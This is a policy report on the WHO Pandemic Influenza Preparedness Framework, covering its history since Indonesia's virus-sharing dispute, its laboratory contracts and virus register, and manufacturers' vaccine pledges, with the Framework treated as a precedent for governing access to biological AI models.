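# The Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, and what it offers for governing access to hazardous biological AI models

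## Why countries stopped sharing influenza viruses and what they agreed in 2011

The Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework is an international arrangement for sharing influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, along with the vaccines, medicines and other benefits that come from studying them. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of World Health Organization (WHO) member states, adopted it on 24 May 2011. It is an access and benefit-sharing arrangement, meaning that those who receive a biological resource owe something to those who supplied it. Countries send the viruses to a network of laboratories that WHO coordinates. Companies that want the viruses sign contracts with WHO, and companies that use the network also pay WHO a yearly contribution. Huvos (2026), in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, called it the only working global system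 of its kind for public health, and counted 86 countries where the companies' money had paid for improvements such as better laboratories and planning. Companies have also promised pandemic vaccine, but none has yet had to deliver any because no influenza pandemic has occurred since 2011.

The Framework also interests people who work on biological AI models, which are trained largely on biological data, for example to predict or design proteins or genomes. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run and alter it without the developer. A model that helps a vaccine designer might also help someone who wants to make a pathogen more dangerous, so somebody has to decide who may have it and on what terms. WHO's members faced a roughly similar decision about viruses, which are useful for defence, hazardous to handle and easy to pass on, and they settled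 it with standard contracts. The precedent is limited because the dispute behind the Framework was about fairness and price, and hardly at all about misuse.

### Why vaccine makers need other countries' viruses

Influenza viruses keep changing, so a vaccine made against an old strain may protect poorly against a new one. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* (Garrett and Fidler, 2007) described the routine that had developed over fifty years. Each year, WHO's collaborating laboratories analysed samples of new viruses, mostly from Asia. A WHO committee then picked the strains most likely to infect people in the coming months, and manufacturers started making vaccines against them. Scientists used the same samples to watch for drug resistance and for mutations that might let a bird virus spread easily between people.

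The virus-sharing system relied on goodwill. *System for global pandemic vaccine development challenged* (2007), an article from CIDRAP News, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service, reports that national laboratories sent viruses to regional ones, which sent them on to one of four centres, in Tokyo, Melbourne, London and Atlanta. WHO's members bore the costs, and the countries that contributed viruses received no compensation.

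Influenza vaccine was scarce. Garrett and Fidler reported that manufacturers made some 250 to 300 million doses a year and that most recipients lived in developed countries. Third World Network, an advocacy group, cited a 2006 WHO estimate that the world's factories could make 350 million doses, or perhaps 500 million at full capacity. If each person needed two doses against a new pandemic virus, 500 million doses would have covered 250 million people. Rich governments had already begun ordering vaccine in advance. A poorer country could therefore supply the virus that a foreign company used to make a vaccine, then find that the vaccine was too expensive or that other buyers had taken all of it.

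### Indonesia's refusal

Indonesia found its first human cases of H5N1, a bird influenza virus, in July 2005. By the end of 2007 it had reported 116 cases, more than any other country. *Viral Sovereignty* (Hong, 2018) reports that 81 percent of the patients died. Until late 2006 the government sent all its clinical specimens to two laboratories in the WHO network, one at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and one at Hong Kong University.

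The government's own account of what went wrong comes from Sedyaningsih, Isfandari, Soendoro and colleagues (2008), in *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism*; the health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, was one of the authors. CIDRAP News' *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008) gives the sequence in detail, and it begins with scientific credit. From April 2006 foreign scientists presented analyses of Indonesian viruses at international meetings without asking Indonesia or even telling it. Others offered Indonesian colleagues co-authorship when the manuscripts were nearly done. The Indonesian authors held that both habits broke WHO guidance of March 2005, under which the reference laboratories were also to get permission before passing viruses outside their own circle. (The guidance was no longer online by the time CIDRAP News looked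 for it.)

In May 2006, eight members of an Indonesian family fell ill. Seven of the cases were confirmed, and seven of the eight people died. Critics abroad faulted Indonesia for releasing the genetic data only to a small group of researchers. In response, the government had its sequences placed in GenBank, a public database. But it also stopped sending specimens abroad to confirm new cases, though it continued to supply the CDC with samples for risk assessment and vaccine development.

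Late in 2006, a journalist confirmed to officials that an Australian company planned to make an H5N1 vaccine from a virus that Indonesia had given to the WHO network. People's Health Movement's *Access and Benefit Sharing* (2017), an advocacy account sympathetic to Indonesia, reports that the company was offering Indonesia the vaccine at US$20 a dose. At that price, one dose for each of Indonesia's more than 200 million people would have cost over US$4 billion. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) notes that WHO also acknowledged that applicants had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without the supplying countries' consent.

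Indonesia stopped sharing viruses altogether. WHO received none from Indonesia after the end of 2006, though the Indonesian authors date the decision to January 2007. Other governments had similar complaints. China had held back samples for a time in 2006 because Western scientists were getting the credit for Chinese discoveries. At a WHO Executive Board meeting in January 2007, the Thai member, Suwit Wibulpolprasert, predicted that when a pandemic came, "they survive and we die". The member from Bahrain asked that each region get a fixed percentage of pandemic vaccine in proportion to its population. Meanwhile, Indonesia prepared an agreement with the manufacturer Baxter International. It was unclear at first whether this would give Baxter exclusive use of the viruses, but Baxter said it would not block sharing with others.

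Attempts to end the standoff went badly. In February 2007 Indonesia's health minister agreed, in a joint statement with WHO, to resume sharing viruses, as UN News reported in *Indonesia to resume supplying UN health agency with bird flu virus samples*. In May Indonesia said that three samples were on their way, but in August David Heymann, a senior WHO official, announced that they contained no living virus. Some sharing resumed in September, although the underlying dispute remained unresolved. *Health Diplomacy and the Enduring Relevance of Foreign Policy Interests* suggests that the minister was partly trying to win support at home, and that Western governments feared setting a precedent by giving in to "viral blackmail". Both may well be true, but they don't settle whether Indonesia's complaint was fair.

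### Whose virus is it?

Indonesia took its legal language from the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which recognises that states have sovereign rights over their own biological resources. Under the Convention, anyone who wants genetic material from a country needs the prior informed consent of its government, and the two sides then agree terms. The concern at the time was that companies from rich countries took biological material from poor ones, made profitable products and gave nothing back, which critics called biopiracy. According to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*, the Indonesian case was the first in which anyone explicitly invoked the Convention over access to a human pathogen. Indonesia's claim to sovereign rights over its viruses became known as viral sovereignty.

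Indonesia had a decent case based on the treaty's wording alone. The treaty defines genetic material as any material of plant, animal, microbial or other origin that contains functional units of heredity, and a genetic resource as genetic material of actual or potential value. An influenza virus would seem to qualify. Fidler, a professor of international law, thought that the treaty's purpose weighed against Indonesia's claim. Its drafters were protecting resources that people had looked after and cultivated, whereas H5N1 had invaded Indonesia and every government wanted to get rid of it. A virus sample's value to humanity also comes from sharing it widely, which fits poorly with a treaty about conservation. The Convention's parties had discussed bird influenza only as a threat to wildlife.

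These seem to me strong objections to using the Convention as a template.

Sovereignty is the default in international law, and in 2006 no treaty obliged Indonesia to share its influenza virus samples. The network through which countries shared these viruses was not based on a treaty, and the International Health Regulations then in force did not cover influenza. Fidler considered this part of Indonesia's position plausible.

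WHO and the United States responded by citing the revised International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting outbreaks, which came into force in June 2007. The US delegation argued that the regulations oblige every country to share data and samples without preconditions, and Margaret Chan, then WHO's Director-General, argued similarly. The Indonesian authors replied that the duty covers only "public health information", which does not include virus samples. The regulations do not expressly mention samples, so lawyers could defend either reading.

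In CIDRAP News' *WHO: Indonesia's withholding of viruses endangers world* (2007), Heymann responded by accusing Indonesia of putting the whole world at risk, including its own people, because vaccines made without Indonesian viruses would match infections there poorly. The risk he described is hard to dispute, but a well-matched vaccine protects only people who can get it, and on access he could offer Indonesia little beyond further talks.

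In a May 2007 resolution, the World Health Assembly recognised the sovereign right of states over their biological resources. It also asked the Director-General to work out terms for sharing viruses and ways of distributing vaccine fairly.

Governments were also developing general law on access and benefit-sharing in these years, and in 2010 the parties to the Convention adopted the Nagoya Protocol. The Protocol, which entered into force in 2014, sets out the Convention's benefit-sharing rules in more detail and relies on agreements between individual providers and users, country by country. The National Academies' *Countering the Pandemic Threat Through Global Coordination on Vaccines* (2022) notes that the Protocol's drafters did not design it with public health in mind or explicitly consider pandemics. Negotiating separately over each virus would be a poor way to start making a vaccine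 quickly, which is a large part of the case for one common set of terms.

### What happened to the vaccine in 2009

The talks that followed the 2007 resolution stalled because developing countries wanted a standard contract for the transfer of viruses to include binding obligations to share benefits, which developed countries opposed. *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* (Fidler, 2010) cites a news report that developed countries were anxious to keep their freedom to order vaccine in advance. The negotiators sent an unfinished text to the Assembly in May 2009, as a new influenza virus, H1N1, was spreading around the world.

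Governments that could afford vaccine bought it at once. The United States placed $650 million in orders with five companies about a month after the virus emerged, according to CIDRAP News' *H1N1 LESSONS LEARNED Vaccination campaign weathered rough road, paid dividends* (2010). Australia ordered in May and bought 21 million doses in all, according to its Department of Health. In July, WHO's vaccine advisers warned that a small number of industrialized countries would have most of the world's supply for the next twelve months, according to *The Strategic Advisory Group of Experts (SAGE) on Immunization*. Fidler writes that developed countries bought virtually everything the companies could make.

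Rich countries then donated vaccine on their own terms. On 17 September 2009, the United States pledged a tenth of the vaccine it bought. On 28 October, with production running late, its health secretary said that Americans at risk would get vaccine first. Australia told its manufacturer, CSL, to meet domestic needs before exporting to the United States. Fidler observed that rich countries agreed to donate only after learning that the virus was mild and that adults needed only one dose, which doubled the supply.

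Donors had pledged about 200 million doses and signed agreements for 122 million. Deliveries began in January 2010, and 60.5 million doses had reached 65 countries by 1 August, according to WHO's *H1N1 Pandemic Vaccine Deployment Update* (2010). Kenya's 730,000 doses arrived on 24 March, South Africa's 3.5 million on 12 May and Côte d'Ivoire's 2.2 million on 28 July. Countries with a listed arrival date before May account for only about 12.5 million of the doses, although some of the others had received part of their supply earlier. By the end of April, the United States had already vaccinated about a quarter of its population. *PIPDeploy* gives a final total of over 78 million doses delivered to 77 countries as of October 2010.

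Donors caused only part of the delay. Before receiving any vaccine, a country had to request it, sign an agreement with WHO and write a national deployment plan. By August 2010, only 82 of the 99 countries that had requested vaccine had finished their plans. Still, events in this mild pandemic followed much the order the Thai delegate had predicted.

The pandemic's effect on the negotiations is less clear. The National Academies treat it as having strengthened the case for a reliable system. Fidler, writing in May 2010, saw no change in anyone's position. He had good reason, because affected countries had shared H1N1 samples without asking for anything in return, and rich countries had used the very advance orders they wanted to protect. He did not think the prospects for a global framework were promising. People's Health Movement's *Pandemic influenza preparedness* reports that WHO's members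 had by then set up a new working group to settle the remaining issues, and that it reached agreement in April 2011. Fidler was therefore too pessimistic about whether governments would agree. His underlying worry was that they would guard their freedom of action more closely in a severe pandemic than in a mild one, and COVID-19 supported that worry. The National Academies write of the "reality of vaccine nationalism" in that pandemic, meaning that governments secured doses for their own people first. The Framework covers only influenza, so its contracts did not apply to COVID-19.

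### The 2011 settlement

The central commitment in WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework* (2011) is that member states will share viruses with pandemic potential and share the benefits "on an equal footing", treating the two as equally important. The commitment covers H5N1 and other influenza viruses with human pandemic potential, but not seasonal influenza viruses or any other pathogens.

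Both camps got part of what they wanted. The members reaffirmed both states' sovereign right over their biological resources and the importance of collective action against health risks, but they did not say outright that a virus is such a resource. The consent that Indonesia had demanded became a standing consent. A country that sends a virus to the network agrees that the network may pass it on to any recipient that accepts the standard terms. A government may still make a private deal with a company, as Indonesia did with Baxter, as long as WHO's laboratories get the same material as a priority.

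Indonesia had asked for a share in whatever came of its own samples. Under the Framework, members instead share benefits according to public health risk and need, with priority for developing countries, especially affected ones that cannot make or obtain vaccine themselves. A country can therefore receive vaccine without ever supplying a virus, and supplying more viruses does not entitle it to more vaccine. This makes the arrangement closer to a common pool than to a sale, and nobody has to work out how much a particular virus contributed to a particular product.

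The legal form is also a compromise. The Framework is a resolution of the Assembly, not a treaty, and was adopted under the article of WHO's constitution on recommendations. States "should" provide viruses in a rapid and timely manner, "as feasible". The binding commitments are in contracts. Laboratories inside the network work under one standard agreement (SMTA1). A vaccine manufacturer or other outside recipient signs another with WHO (SMTA2), under which disputes that negotiation cannot resolve go to binding arbitration. The yearly payment, the Partnership Contribution, is a separate obligation for companies that use the network.

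This gave developing countries the binding terms they had sought, though only with companies. A manufacturer may owe WHO part of its output, but the government of the country where its factory is located is not a party to the contract, and nothing in the resolution would stop that government from doing what Australia did with CSL in 2009.

The World Health Assembly oversees the Framework and can change its text, as it did in May 2019 when it amended a footnote to the manufacturers' contract. The Director-General handles most of the administration, which includes entering into contracts with outside recipients, deciding how to spend the companies' money, and reporting to the Assembly every two years. An Advisory Group of 18 experts, drawn from three member states in each of WHO's six regions, monitors how the Framework is working and reports to the Director-General each year. The group also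 advises on how to spend the money, but it has no administrative powers.

If a laboratory in the network seriously breaches its contract, the Director-General may suspend or revoke its WHO designation. A company that breaks its contract may face arbitration. The Framework contains no comparable penalty for a member state that stops sending viruses, as Indonesia did.

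## How the WHO laboratory network moves and tracks viruses

Countries share viruses under the Framework through the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS), a laboratory network that WHO coordinates. The network had collected influenza viruses for more than half a century before it took its present name in 2011. Most of its members are national influenza centres, which collect and test samples in their own countries. WHO counted 151 of these centres in 127 countries by mid-2023.

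Far fewer laboratories do the more specialised work. An expert group that reviewed the Framework for WHO in 2016 counted six collaborating centres, which analyse viruses from many countries and prepare them for vaccine makers. It also counted thirteen H5 reference laboratories, which do some of the same work for H5 viruses such as H5N1, and four essential regulatory laboratories, which help develop and standardise vaccines.

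### From a patient to a manufacturer

Suppose a farm worker catches H5N1 from poultry, and a hospital sends a swab to the national influenza centre. National rules govern this transfer, because only laboratories that WHO has designated or recognised can be parties to *Standard Material Transfer Agreement 1 (SMTA 1)*, WHO's contract for transfers inside the network. The national centre runs preliminary tests. If it suspects a virus with pandemic potential, it should ship the specimen, or virus grown from it, within one week.

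The country decides which collaborating centre or H5 reference laboratory receives the shipment. SMTA1 applies to the transfer, with the national centre as provider and the other laboratory as recipient. The provider must record the shipment in the Influenza Virus Traceability Mechanism, WHO's online register of where these viruses go. Some laboratories struggle with shipping costs, so WHO runs a shipping fund. According to WHO's 2016 review, manufacturers' annual payments had covered the fund's entire cost since 2015.

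Scientists at the collaborating centre identify the subtype, grow the virus, sequence its genes, study how the immune system recognises it and test whether antiviral drugs still work against it. WHO uses these results to judge the threat. In 2016 it introduced a tool that experts use to score how likely a virus is to start spreading steadily between people and how badly the population would suffer if it did.

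If the virus looks worrying enough, a collaborating centre or regulatory laboratory may turn it into a candidate vaccine virus, from which a manufacturer can make vaccine. The laboratory usually weakens the virus so that it doesn't cause severe illness and makes sure it grows well in eggs or cell culture. The altered virus must still provoke the right immune response. SMTA1 also covers transfers of the candidate vaccine virus between network laboratories, and the register can link that virus to the original sample.

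A manufacturer can receive the candidate vaccine virus only after signing SMTA2, the separate contract with WHO. The laboratory that sends the virus records the shipment. From March 2011 to February 2016, the network shared 174 candidate vaccine viruses with manufacturers and other outside laboratories, and 79 with its own members.

### Why manufacturers come back twice a year

An H5N1 vaccine has few buyers until a pandemic threatens, but companies sell seasonal influenza vaccine every year and need regular advice on which strains to use. WHO gathers experts from the network twice a year, once for each hemisphere's winter, to review the viruses in circulation and recommend what the coming season's vaccines should contain (WHO, 2026).

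These recommendations are based on recent samples from the national centres. In its *Operational guidance for sharing seasonal influenza viruses with WHO Collaborating Centres*, the Pan American Health Organization asks each centre to send a selection collected in the previous four to eight weeks. It gives priority to viruses whose subtype the centre can't determine and to those from clinically significant cases or unusual outbreaks. The experts also consider animal influenza viruses that have infected people. At the February 2023 meeting, for example, they proposed one new candidate vaccine virus for pandemic preparedness.

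A company that makes seasonal vaccine therefore depends on the network whether or not a pandemic comes. In a dispute with WHO, it could lose access to the laboratories whose work supports its ordinary business. This gives companies a continuing reason to cooperate, which they would not have if the network handled only rare pandemic threats.

The Framework excludes seasonal viruses, which weakens WHO's leverage. A company can receive them without signing SMTA2, and so without promising any pandemic vaccine, though it still owes the annual payment if it uses the network. WHO's reviewers recommended studying whether to include seasonal viruses in the Framework. Including them would attach conditions to the material that companies need most often.

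### What the laboratories agree to

SMTA1 is a short contract that laboratories usually accept without signing. Laboratories already in the network in 2011 accepted it by accepting WHO's terms of reference, and those that joined later did so by accepting their WHO designation or recognition. Either party to a transfer may ask for a signed copy, but nobody has to negotiate before an urgent shipment. The contract renewed automatically at the end of 2021 and runs until the end of 2031 unless the World Health Assembly decides otherwise.

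Under SMTA1, the supplying laboratory also consents in advance to onward transfer. Other network laboratories may receive the material on the same terms, and an outside organisation may receive it once it has entered into an SMTA2. The supplying laboratory cannot veto a particular recipient, which makes the system fast.

Both laboratories must handle the material according to WHO guidelines and national biosafety standards. The provider gives no warranty that the material is safe, pure or viable, or that the accompanying data are correct. Each laboratory is fully responsible for obeying its own country's rules on biosafety, biosecurity, import and export. WHO has therefore left most of the detailed safety rules, and all legal enforcement, to governments.

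Two clauses address Indonesia's complaint about scientific credit almost directly. The recipient must "actively seek the participation of scientists" from the laboratory where the sample originated, especially if that laboratory is in a developing country. This applies to research projects as well as to preparing manuscripts, so offering co-authorship only when a paper is nearly finished would not meet the requirement. The recipient must also acknowledge its collaborators, including the countries and laboratories that provided specimens, in presentations and publications.

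The intellectual property clause is weaker. Neither laboratory "should seek to obtain" intellectual property rights on the materials, whereas most other duties in WHO's text use "shall". A laboratory that applied for a patent on a shared virus could argue that it had ignored advice without breaking a rule. Rights obtained before the Framework's adoption remain valid. If the provider used patented technology to modify a virus, the recipient must respect that patent. The clause covers the materials and doesn't mention vaccines or other products developed from them.

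The process for settling disputes between laboratories does not guarantee a resolution. The laboratories first negotiate, and if that fails, either may take the matter to WHO's Director-General, who may consult the Framework's Advisory Group and make recommendations. The Director-General then reports to the World Health Assembly. Laboratories, unlike manufacturers, do not face binding arbitration. The Director-General can revoke a laboratory's designation, but might hesitate to do so if the network needs that laboratory.

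WHO's 2016 review concluded that laboratories keep to these terms, but it relied on the laboratories' own assessments and on surveys of national centres. The same reviewers found that national centres generally failed to record their shipments, although SMTA1 requires them to, so that conclusion can't be quite right, at least on record-keeping.

### The register and its gaps

In November 2007, less than a year after Indonesia stopped sharing its viruses, governments asked WHO for a way to trace shared viruses. WHO's *Influenza Virus Traceability Mechanism (IVTM)* dates the mechanism's first version to December 2010 and the current one to June 2020. Before 2010, a country that contributed a virus had no system for tracking where the virus went next.

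According to WHO's *About IVTM*, the register has separate entries for original specimens, viruses, nucleic acids (the virus's genetic material) and shipments. Users can follow a virus's transfers on a map or open a "derivation tree", which links a sample to the materials that laboratories made from it. WHO's *Virus sharing* adds that users can see test results for the materials. Anyone can consult the register online, so a health ministry doesn't need to ask a foreign laboratory what became of its sample.

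WHO uses the register to identify who has received these viruses and must therefore sign an SMTA2. Missing entries could weaken benefit-sharing as well as transparency.

Entries in the register are often missing. The sender should record each transfer when it ships the material, and the recipient should record it again on arrival, so that a mismatch reveals an error. WHO's reviewers found that collaborating centres used the register consistently but many national centres did not. The collaborating centres had to fill in both sides afterwards, so the second entry no longer served as a check on the first. The reviewers attributed the gaps mainly to a lack of knowledge and training. National centres deal mostly with seasonal viruses, which don't belong in the register, and some had hardly used it. In 2016 the register held more than 1,000 virus records and over 1,100 shipment records, covering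 19 subtypes.

Even a complete register would omit viruses that countries never sent and people who work from a published genetic sequence without receiving any material. It also wouldn't show what a recipient does with a virus in its own laboratory. Influenza viruses multiply, so a recipient can grow as much as it likes from one vial, and the sender can keep its own stock. A shipment record is useful for showing that one more organisation has had the virus since a certain date, but it is far from enough to supervise what that organisation does with it.

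### What the network checks about recipients

SMTA1 does not screen recipients for malicious intent, which was hardly at issue when governments negotiated the Framework. The contract doesn't require anyone to vet staff, review the purpose of an experiment or refuse a suspicious request. A laboratory inside the network qualifies through its WHO designation or recognition, and an outside organisation qualifies by concluding an SMTA2. Both conditions establish only the recipient's identity and obligations.

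This matters less inside the network, whose members are known laboratories, many of which have worked together for decades. A malicious employee could still misuse a virus, but an impostor would find it hard to become a national influenza centre. It matters more for laboratories outside the network, which received 92 of the 156 shipments of viruses with pandemic potential that the register shows leaving collaborating centres and regulatory laboratories in the year to July 2015.

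National law may supply the missing check. Both parties must follow their countries' biosecurity rules, and a government can require a licence, an inspection or background checks before a laboratory holds a dangerous virus, so the protection varies by country. A candidate vaccine virus is also less dangerous than the original because a laboratory has usually weakened it, but SMTA1 covers unmodified samples too.

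### Do countries send their viruses?

The National Academies concluded that the Framework had helped virus sharing in the years after its adoption. The early figures fit that view. Sharing within the network peaked at 370 viruses with pandemic potential between August 2012 and July 2013. It then declined, which WHO's reviewers called worrying. There were 156 outgoing shipments in the year to July 2015, 71 percent fewer than the year before. The following year, collaborating centres recorded sharing only 84 viruses in the register. Missing entries probably don't explain the drop, since these centres kept their records consistently.

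A lower total doesn't prove that governments became less willing to share, because countries can share only the viruses they find. The peak year included the emergence in China of H7N9, another bird influenza virus that infects people. A fairer test compares the number of viruses each country shared to its number of confirmed human cases. The Advisory Group made this comparison for H5N1, H7N9 and two other subtypes between 2011 and 2016. It found that some countries had shared considerably fewer viruses than they had cases, so at least part of the problem was a failure to share.

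Some of the causes were mundane. National centres didn't always understand that sending a genetic sequence doesn't replace sending the virus, and they interpreted the Framework's phrase "as feasible" differently. Export permits could involve several ministries. Respondents to a 2021 WHO survey, cited by the National Academies, also mentioned customs delays, repeated layers of approval and a shortage of couriers qualified to carry such material. After the 2016 review, WHO wrote its *Operational Guidance on Sharing Influenza Viruses* to help laboratories choose and ship samples, which can reduce confusion and perhaps help with paperwork.

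It won't do much about countries' reluctance to share viruses. The reviewers heard that countries worried about losing control and sovereign rights, concerns similar to those Indonesia had raised a decade earlier. The National Academies, drawing on work by Elbe and Buckland-Merrett, add that countries may fear the economic damage of being named as the source of an outbreak. The Framework offers no compensation for that damage. When a human virus arrived late or not at all, the network sometimes used an animal sample to assess the risk and prepare a candidate vaccine virus. This is a sensible fallback, but the animal virus may lack changes that arose in the infected person.

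WHO later adopted a simpler measure, the percentage of member states with human cases of animal influenza that shared viruses with the network. It reported 80 percent for 2021 and 57 percent for 2022, and gave the number of countries as seven. Four out of seven is 57 percent, but no whole number out of seven gives 80 percent, so the 2021 figure must have been based on a different number of countries. If it was four out of five, four countries shared viruses in both years, and the percentage fell only because the number of countries that had cases but did not share viruses rose from one to three.

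Even in a year with more outbreaks, the measure would be sensitive to a single country's decision. Nine countries reported human infections with bird influenza for 2024 and four reported human infections with pig influenza viruses, according to *Zoonotic influenza*, from the European Union's disease-control agency (ECDC). With at most 13 countries in the count, one government's decision would move the result by roughly eight percentage points or more. As worded, the measure also leaves out how many viruses a country sent and how quickly it sent them.

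Shipments of influenza samples in general look healthier. From January 2022 to June 2023, 104 countries made 328 shipments to collaborating centres through WHO's fund, or about 219 a year. This is close to the 213 that the fund supported in the year to July 2016. WHO took the rise during 2023 as a sign that sharing was returning to its level before COVID-19. However, these totals combine seasonal and pandemic viruses, and most samples that national centres handle are seasonal. The totals show that the transport system works, but they are weak evidence of whether a government would release a politically sensitive virus.

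### H7N9, H5N1 and the American withdrawal

China's handling of H7N9 shows how sharing can change during one outbreak. When the virus emerged in 2013, China shared its genetic sequences rapidly, and the network, in a self-assessment, called the overall response prompt and comprehensive. Relations later worsened. According to press reports in August 2018, China had withheld H7N9 samples from American laboratories for more than a year, despite repeated requests.

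The Framework's wording makes it unclear whether this broke any commitment. A country may choose which collaborating centre receives its virus, and China has one in Beijing. WHO's reviewers had already found that countries with both a national centre and a collaborating centre were unsure whether a transfer between the two was enough. The literal text seems to allow it, but the other members hardly intended for a virus to stay in its own country, and the reviewers wrote that the Framework was meant to have viruses shared internationally.

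The network's work on H5N1 has since grown considerably. Willgert's *Zoonotic avian influenza and options for mitigation measures* lists 1,010 reported human cases and 474 deaths in 25 countries between 1997 and September 2025. The variant behind the recent outbreaks had reached American dairy cattle by March 2024. *Overseas Emerging Respiratory Virus Intelligence* (2026), from PHF Science, New Zealand's public health science institute, counts 86 human cases of that variant since January 2022, 75 of them in the Americas. About half of those infected had been exposed to dairy cattle, and there was no evidence of sustained spread between people.

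These case counts don't measure how well countries shared viruses, because a government can report an infection promptly without sending anyone the virus. Judging sharing during the outbreaks of 2024 to 2026 would require the kind of country-by-country comparison that the Advisory Group made for 2011 to 2016, ideally with shipping dates.

The United States' withdrawal from WHO, which took effect in January 2026, is more awkward because cases are concentrated in the Americas. The CDC in Atlanta houses one of the collaborating centres, and viruses with pandemic potential have come from the United States. As a non-member, the country is no longer among the states expected to share them under the Framework.

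SMTA1 stops applying to a laboratory only if WHO suspends or revokes its designation, the laboratory formally withdraws from the network, or the two agree to end it. A government's departure from WHO is not one of these conditions, so under the contract's wording the Atlanta centre could go on receiving and sending viruses on the same terms. Even if the centre formally withdrew from the network, it would keep the obligations it already had. Whether it continues to share viruses in practice depends on the American government, which controls the CDC and has made no promise under SMTA1. Other countries could send their samples to a different collaborating centre, but they could not replace viruses from American patients if the United States stopped supplying them.

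## The contract manufacturers sign in return for viruses

Standard Material Transfer Agreement 2 (SMTA2) is WHO's contract with outside recipients of pandemic viruses. It sets out the vaccines, medicines, tests or other help that a recipient owes in return. The World Health Assembly adopted a model text in 2011, and WHO negotiates a separate version with each recipient.

WHO and the recipient are the only parties to the contract. Under the model text, neither the country that sent the virus nor a country that was counting on the company's vaccine has a right to take the company to arbitration. Both have to rely on WHO to do it.

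Although the agreement is called standard, it leaves many legal terms to negotiation. In the model that WHO attached to the Framework, eight articles contain only a note that the parties will agree the terms. These include the articles on liability, duration, termination, governing law and force majeure (events that excuse a party from performing). Governments settled what kinds of benefit a recipient could offer, but WHO has had to negotiate with each manufacturer the terms that determine how easily the company could get out of its promise.

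### What each recipient has to offer

In WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts*, recipients fall into three categories. Category A consists of companies that make influenza vaccines or antiviral medicines. Each must choose at least two of six options:

- donate at least 10 percent of its real-time pandemic vaccine production to WHO
- reserve at least 10 percent of that production for WHO at affordable prices
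- donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral treatment
- reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices
- license its technology and know-how to manufacturers in developing countries on fair and reasonable terms, with affordable royalties
- grant royalty-free licences, either to those manufacturers or to WHO, which may pass them on

A footnote to the two vaccine options allows anything from 5 to 20 percent of real-time production. Real-time production means output as it leaves the factory during a pandemic, so WHO should get its share of each batch at the same time as richer customers get theirs. The model text does not define an affordable price and has the letter X where the number of antiviral courses should be.

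A vaccine maker can meet its whole obligation by donating some doses and selling others cheaply. Knowledge Ecology International's *Article 10. WHO Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing System* (2023), a commentary from a group that campaigns on access to medicines, found that every vaccine maker with an agreement had done this and that none had offered a licence.

That is a loss, because a factory in a developing country could supply its own region even if other governments closed their borders to vaccine exports. But a licence alone wouldn't get such a factory running. Making influenza vaccine takes practical knowledge that patents don't contain, and the royalty-free option covers intellectual property without mentioning know-how. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* (2025), by a Sanofi employee and a former employee of the vaccine maker Seqirus, makes a similar point when it argues against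 compulsory patent waivers. It favours voluntary licences, but the companies have had that option under SMTA2 since 2011.

Category B covers manufacturers of other products, such as diagnostic tests. They choose only one option. They can grant either kind of licence, donate or reserve test kits, support laboratories in developing countries, or help transfer technology there. Two companies have signed. In 2016 Quidel agreed to reserve at least 250,000 diagnostic kits for WHO at affordable prices, and in 2018 Becton Dickinson promised to donate 25 million syringes. The 2011 text doesn't list syringes among the Category B options, so WHO was evidently willing to accept a useful contribution from outside the list.

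Universities, research institutes and biotechnology companies belong to Category C. They must "consider contributing", as appropriate, to measures such as donating vaccines, transferring technology and training laboratory staff. A university can therefore comply by considering these measures, even if it carries out none of them. Knowledge Ecology International found the same non-binding wording in every Category C agreement it reviewed.

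WHO lists 76 agreements with academic institutions and says that 29 of these institutions offered a contribution anyway, usually training. The University of Siena, for example, worked with WHO on a workshop about laboratory quality and biosafety, attended by 13 people from 12 countries, including Indonesia. This benefit is modest, but the university has delivered it, whereas the vaccine makers' promises take effect only in a pandemic.

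Light terms make sense for a university, which produces no vaccines to share and might abandon a research project if the paperwork became too heavy. They make less sense for a biotechnology company, which could use a virus to develop something valuable and sell it to a larger firm. The model text sets no payment for that.

All recipients must handle the viruses according to WHO guidelines and national biosafety standards and, where applicable, acknowledge the WHO laboratories that supplied them. Laboratories inside the network have stricter duties towards the countries that send samples. They must involve scientists from those countries, and a clause discourages patents on the materials. SMTA2 contains neither provision. A company could patent a modified virus without breaching the model text, although such patents were among the grievances that led to the Framework.

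### What the vaccine makers promised

Knowledge Ecology International lists 14 agreements with vaccine makers as of February 2023. The table groups them by the share of real-time production each company promised.

| Donated | Reserved at affordable prices | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | Seqirus |
| 9% | 1% | MedImmune |
| 8% | 2% | BIKEN, China National Biotech Group, Denka Seiken, GSK, Kitasato Daiichi Sankyo, KM Biologics, Serum Institute of India, Sinovac, Takeda |
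| 7.5% | 7.5% | Sanofi Pasteur |
| 7% | 3% | Green Cross |
| 5% | 5% | Government Pharmaceutical Organization (Thailand) |

In practice, WHO has accepted 10 percent as a combined total for the two options. The model text sets 10 percent for each, so a company that took both at that level would commit 20 percent, but in 12 of the 14 agreements the two shares add up to exactly 10 percent. Even the footnote's lower limit of 5 percent seems not to have been applied, since only Sanofi and the Thai company promised at least that much under both options.

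*Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* expresses doubt that WHO has the bargaining power governments expected when they made it the go-between, and these numbers seem to support that doubt. Each manufacturer is one of a few possible suppliers of something every government will want. WHO also had reason to settle for less. Knowledge Ecology International argues that companies are less likely to take part when the obligations are heavier, because they may be able to get viruses or genetic sequences elsewhere. A smaller share from nearly every large company could be worth more than a larger share from a few. WHO did fairly well on price, since most of the companies will donate at least four doses for every one they sell.

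### Seqirus as an example

Seqirus UK Limited signed its current agreement on 14 March 2017. It chose the two vaccine options, promising to donate 10 percent of its real-time production and reserve another 2.5 percent at affordable prices. Seqirus belongs to the Australian company CSL. In 2009, the Australian government told CSL to meet domestic needs before exporting vaccine.

If WHO declared an influenza pandemic and Seqirus released 16 million doses in one month, the company would owe WHO 1.6 million free doses and have to offer it another 400,000 for sale. If each person needs two doses, these 2 million doses would be enough for a million people. The other 14 million would go to the company's own customers. If production doubled the next month, the number of doses set aside for WHO would double too.

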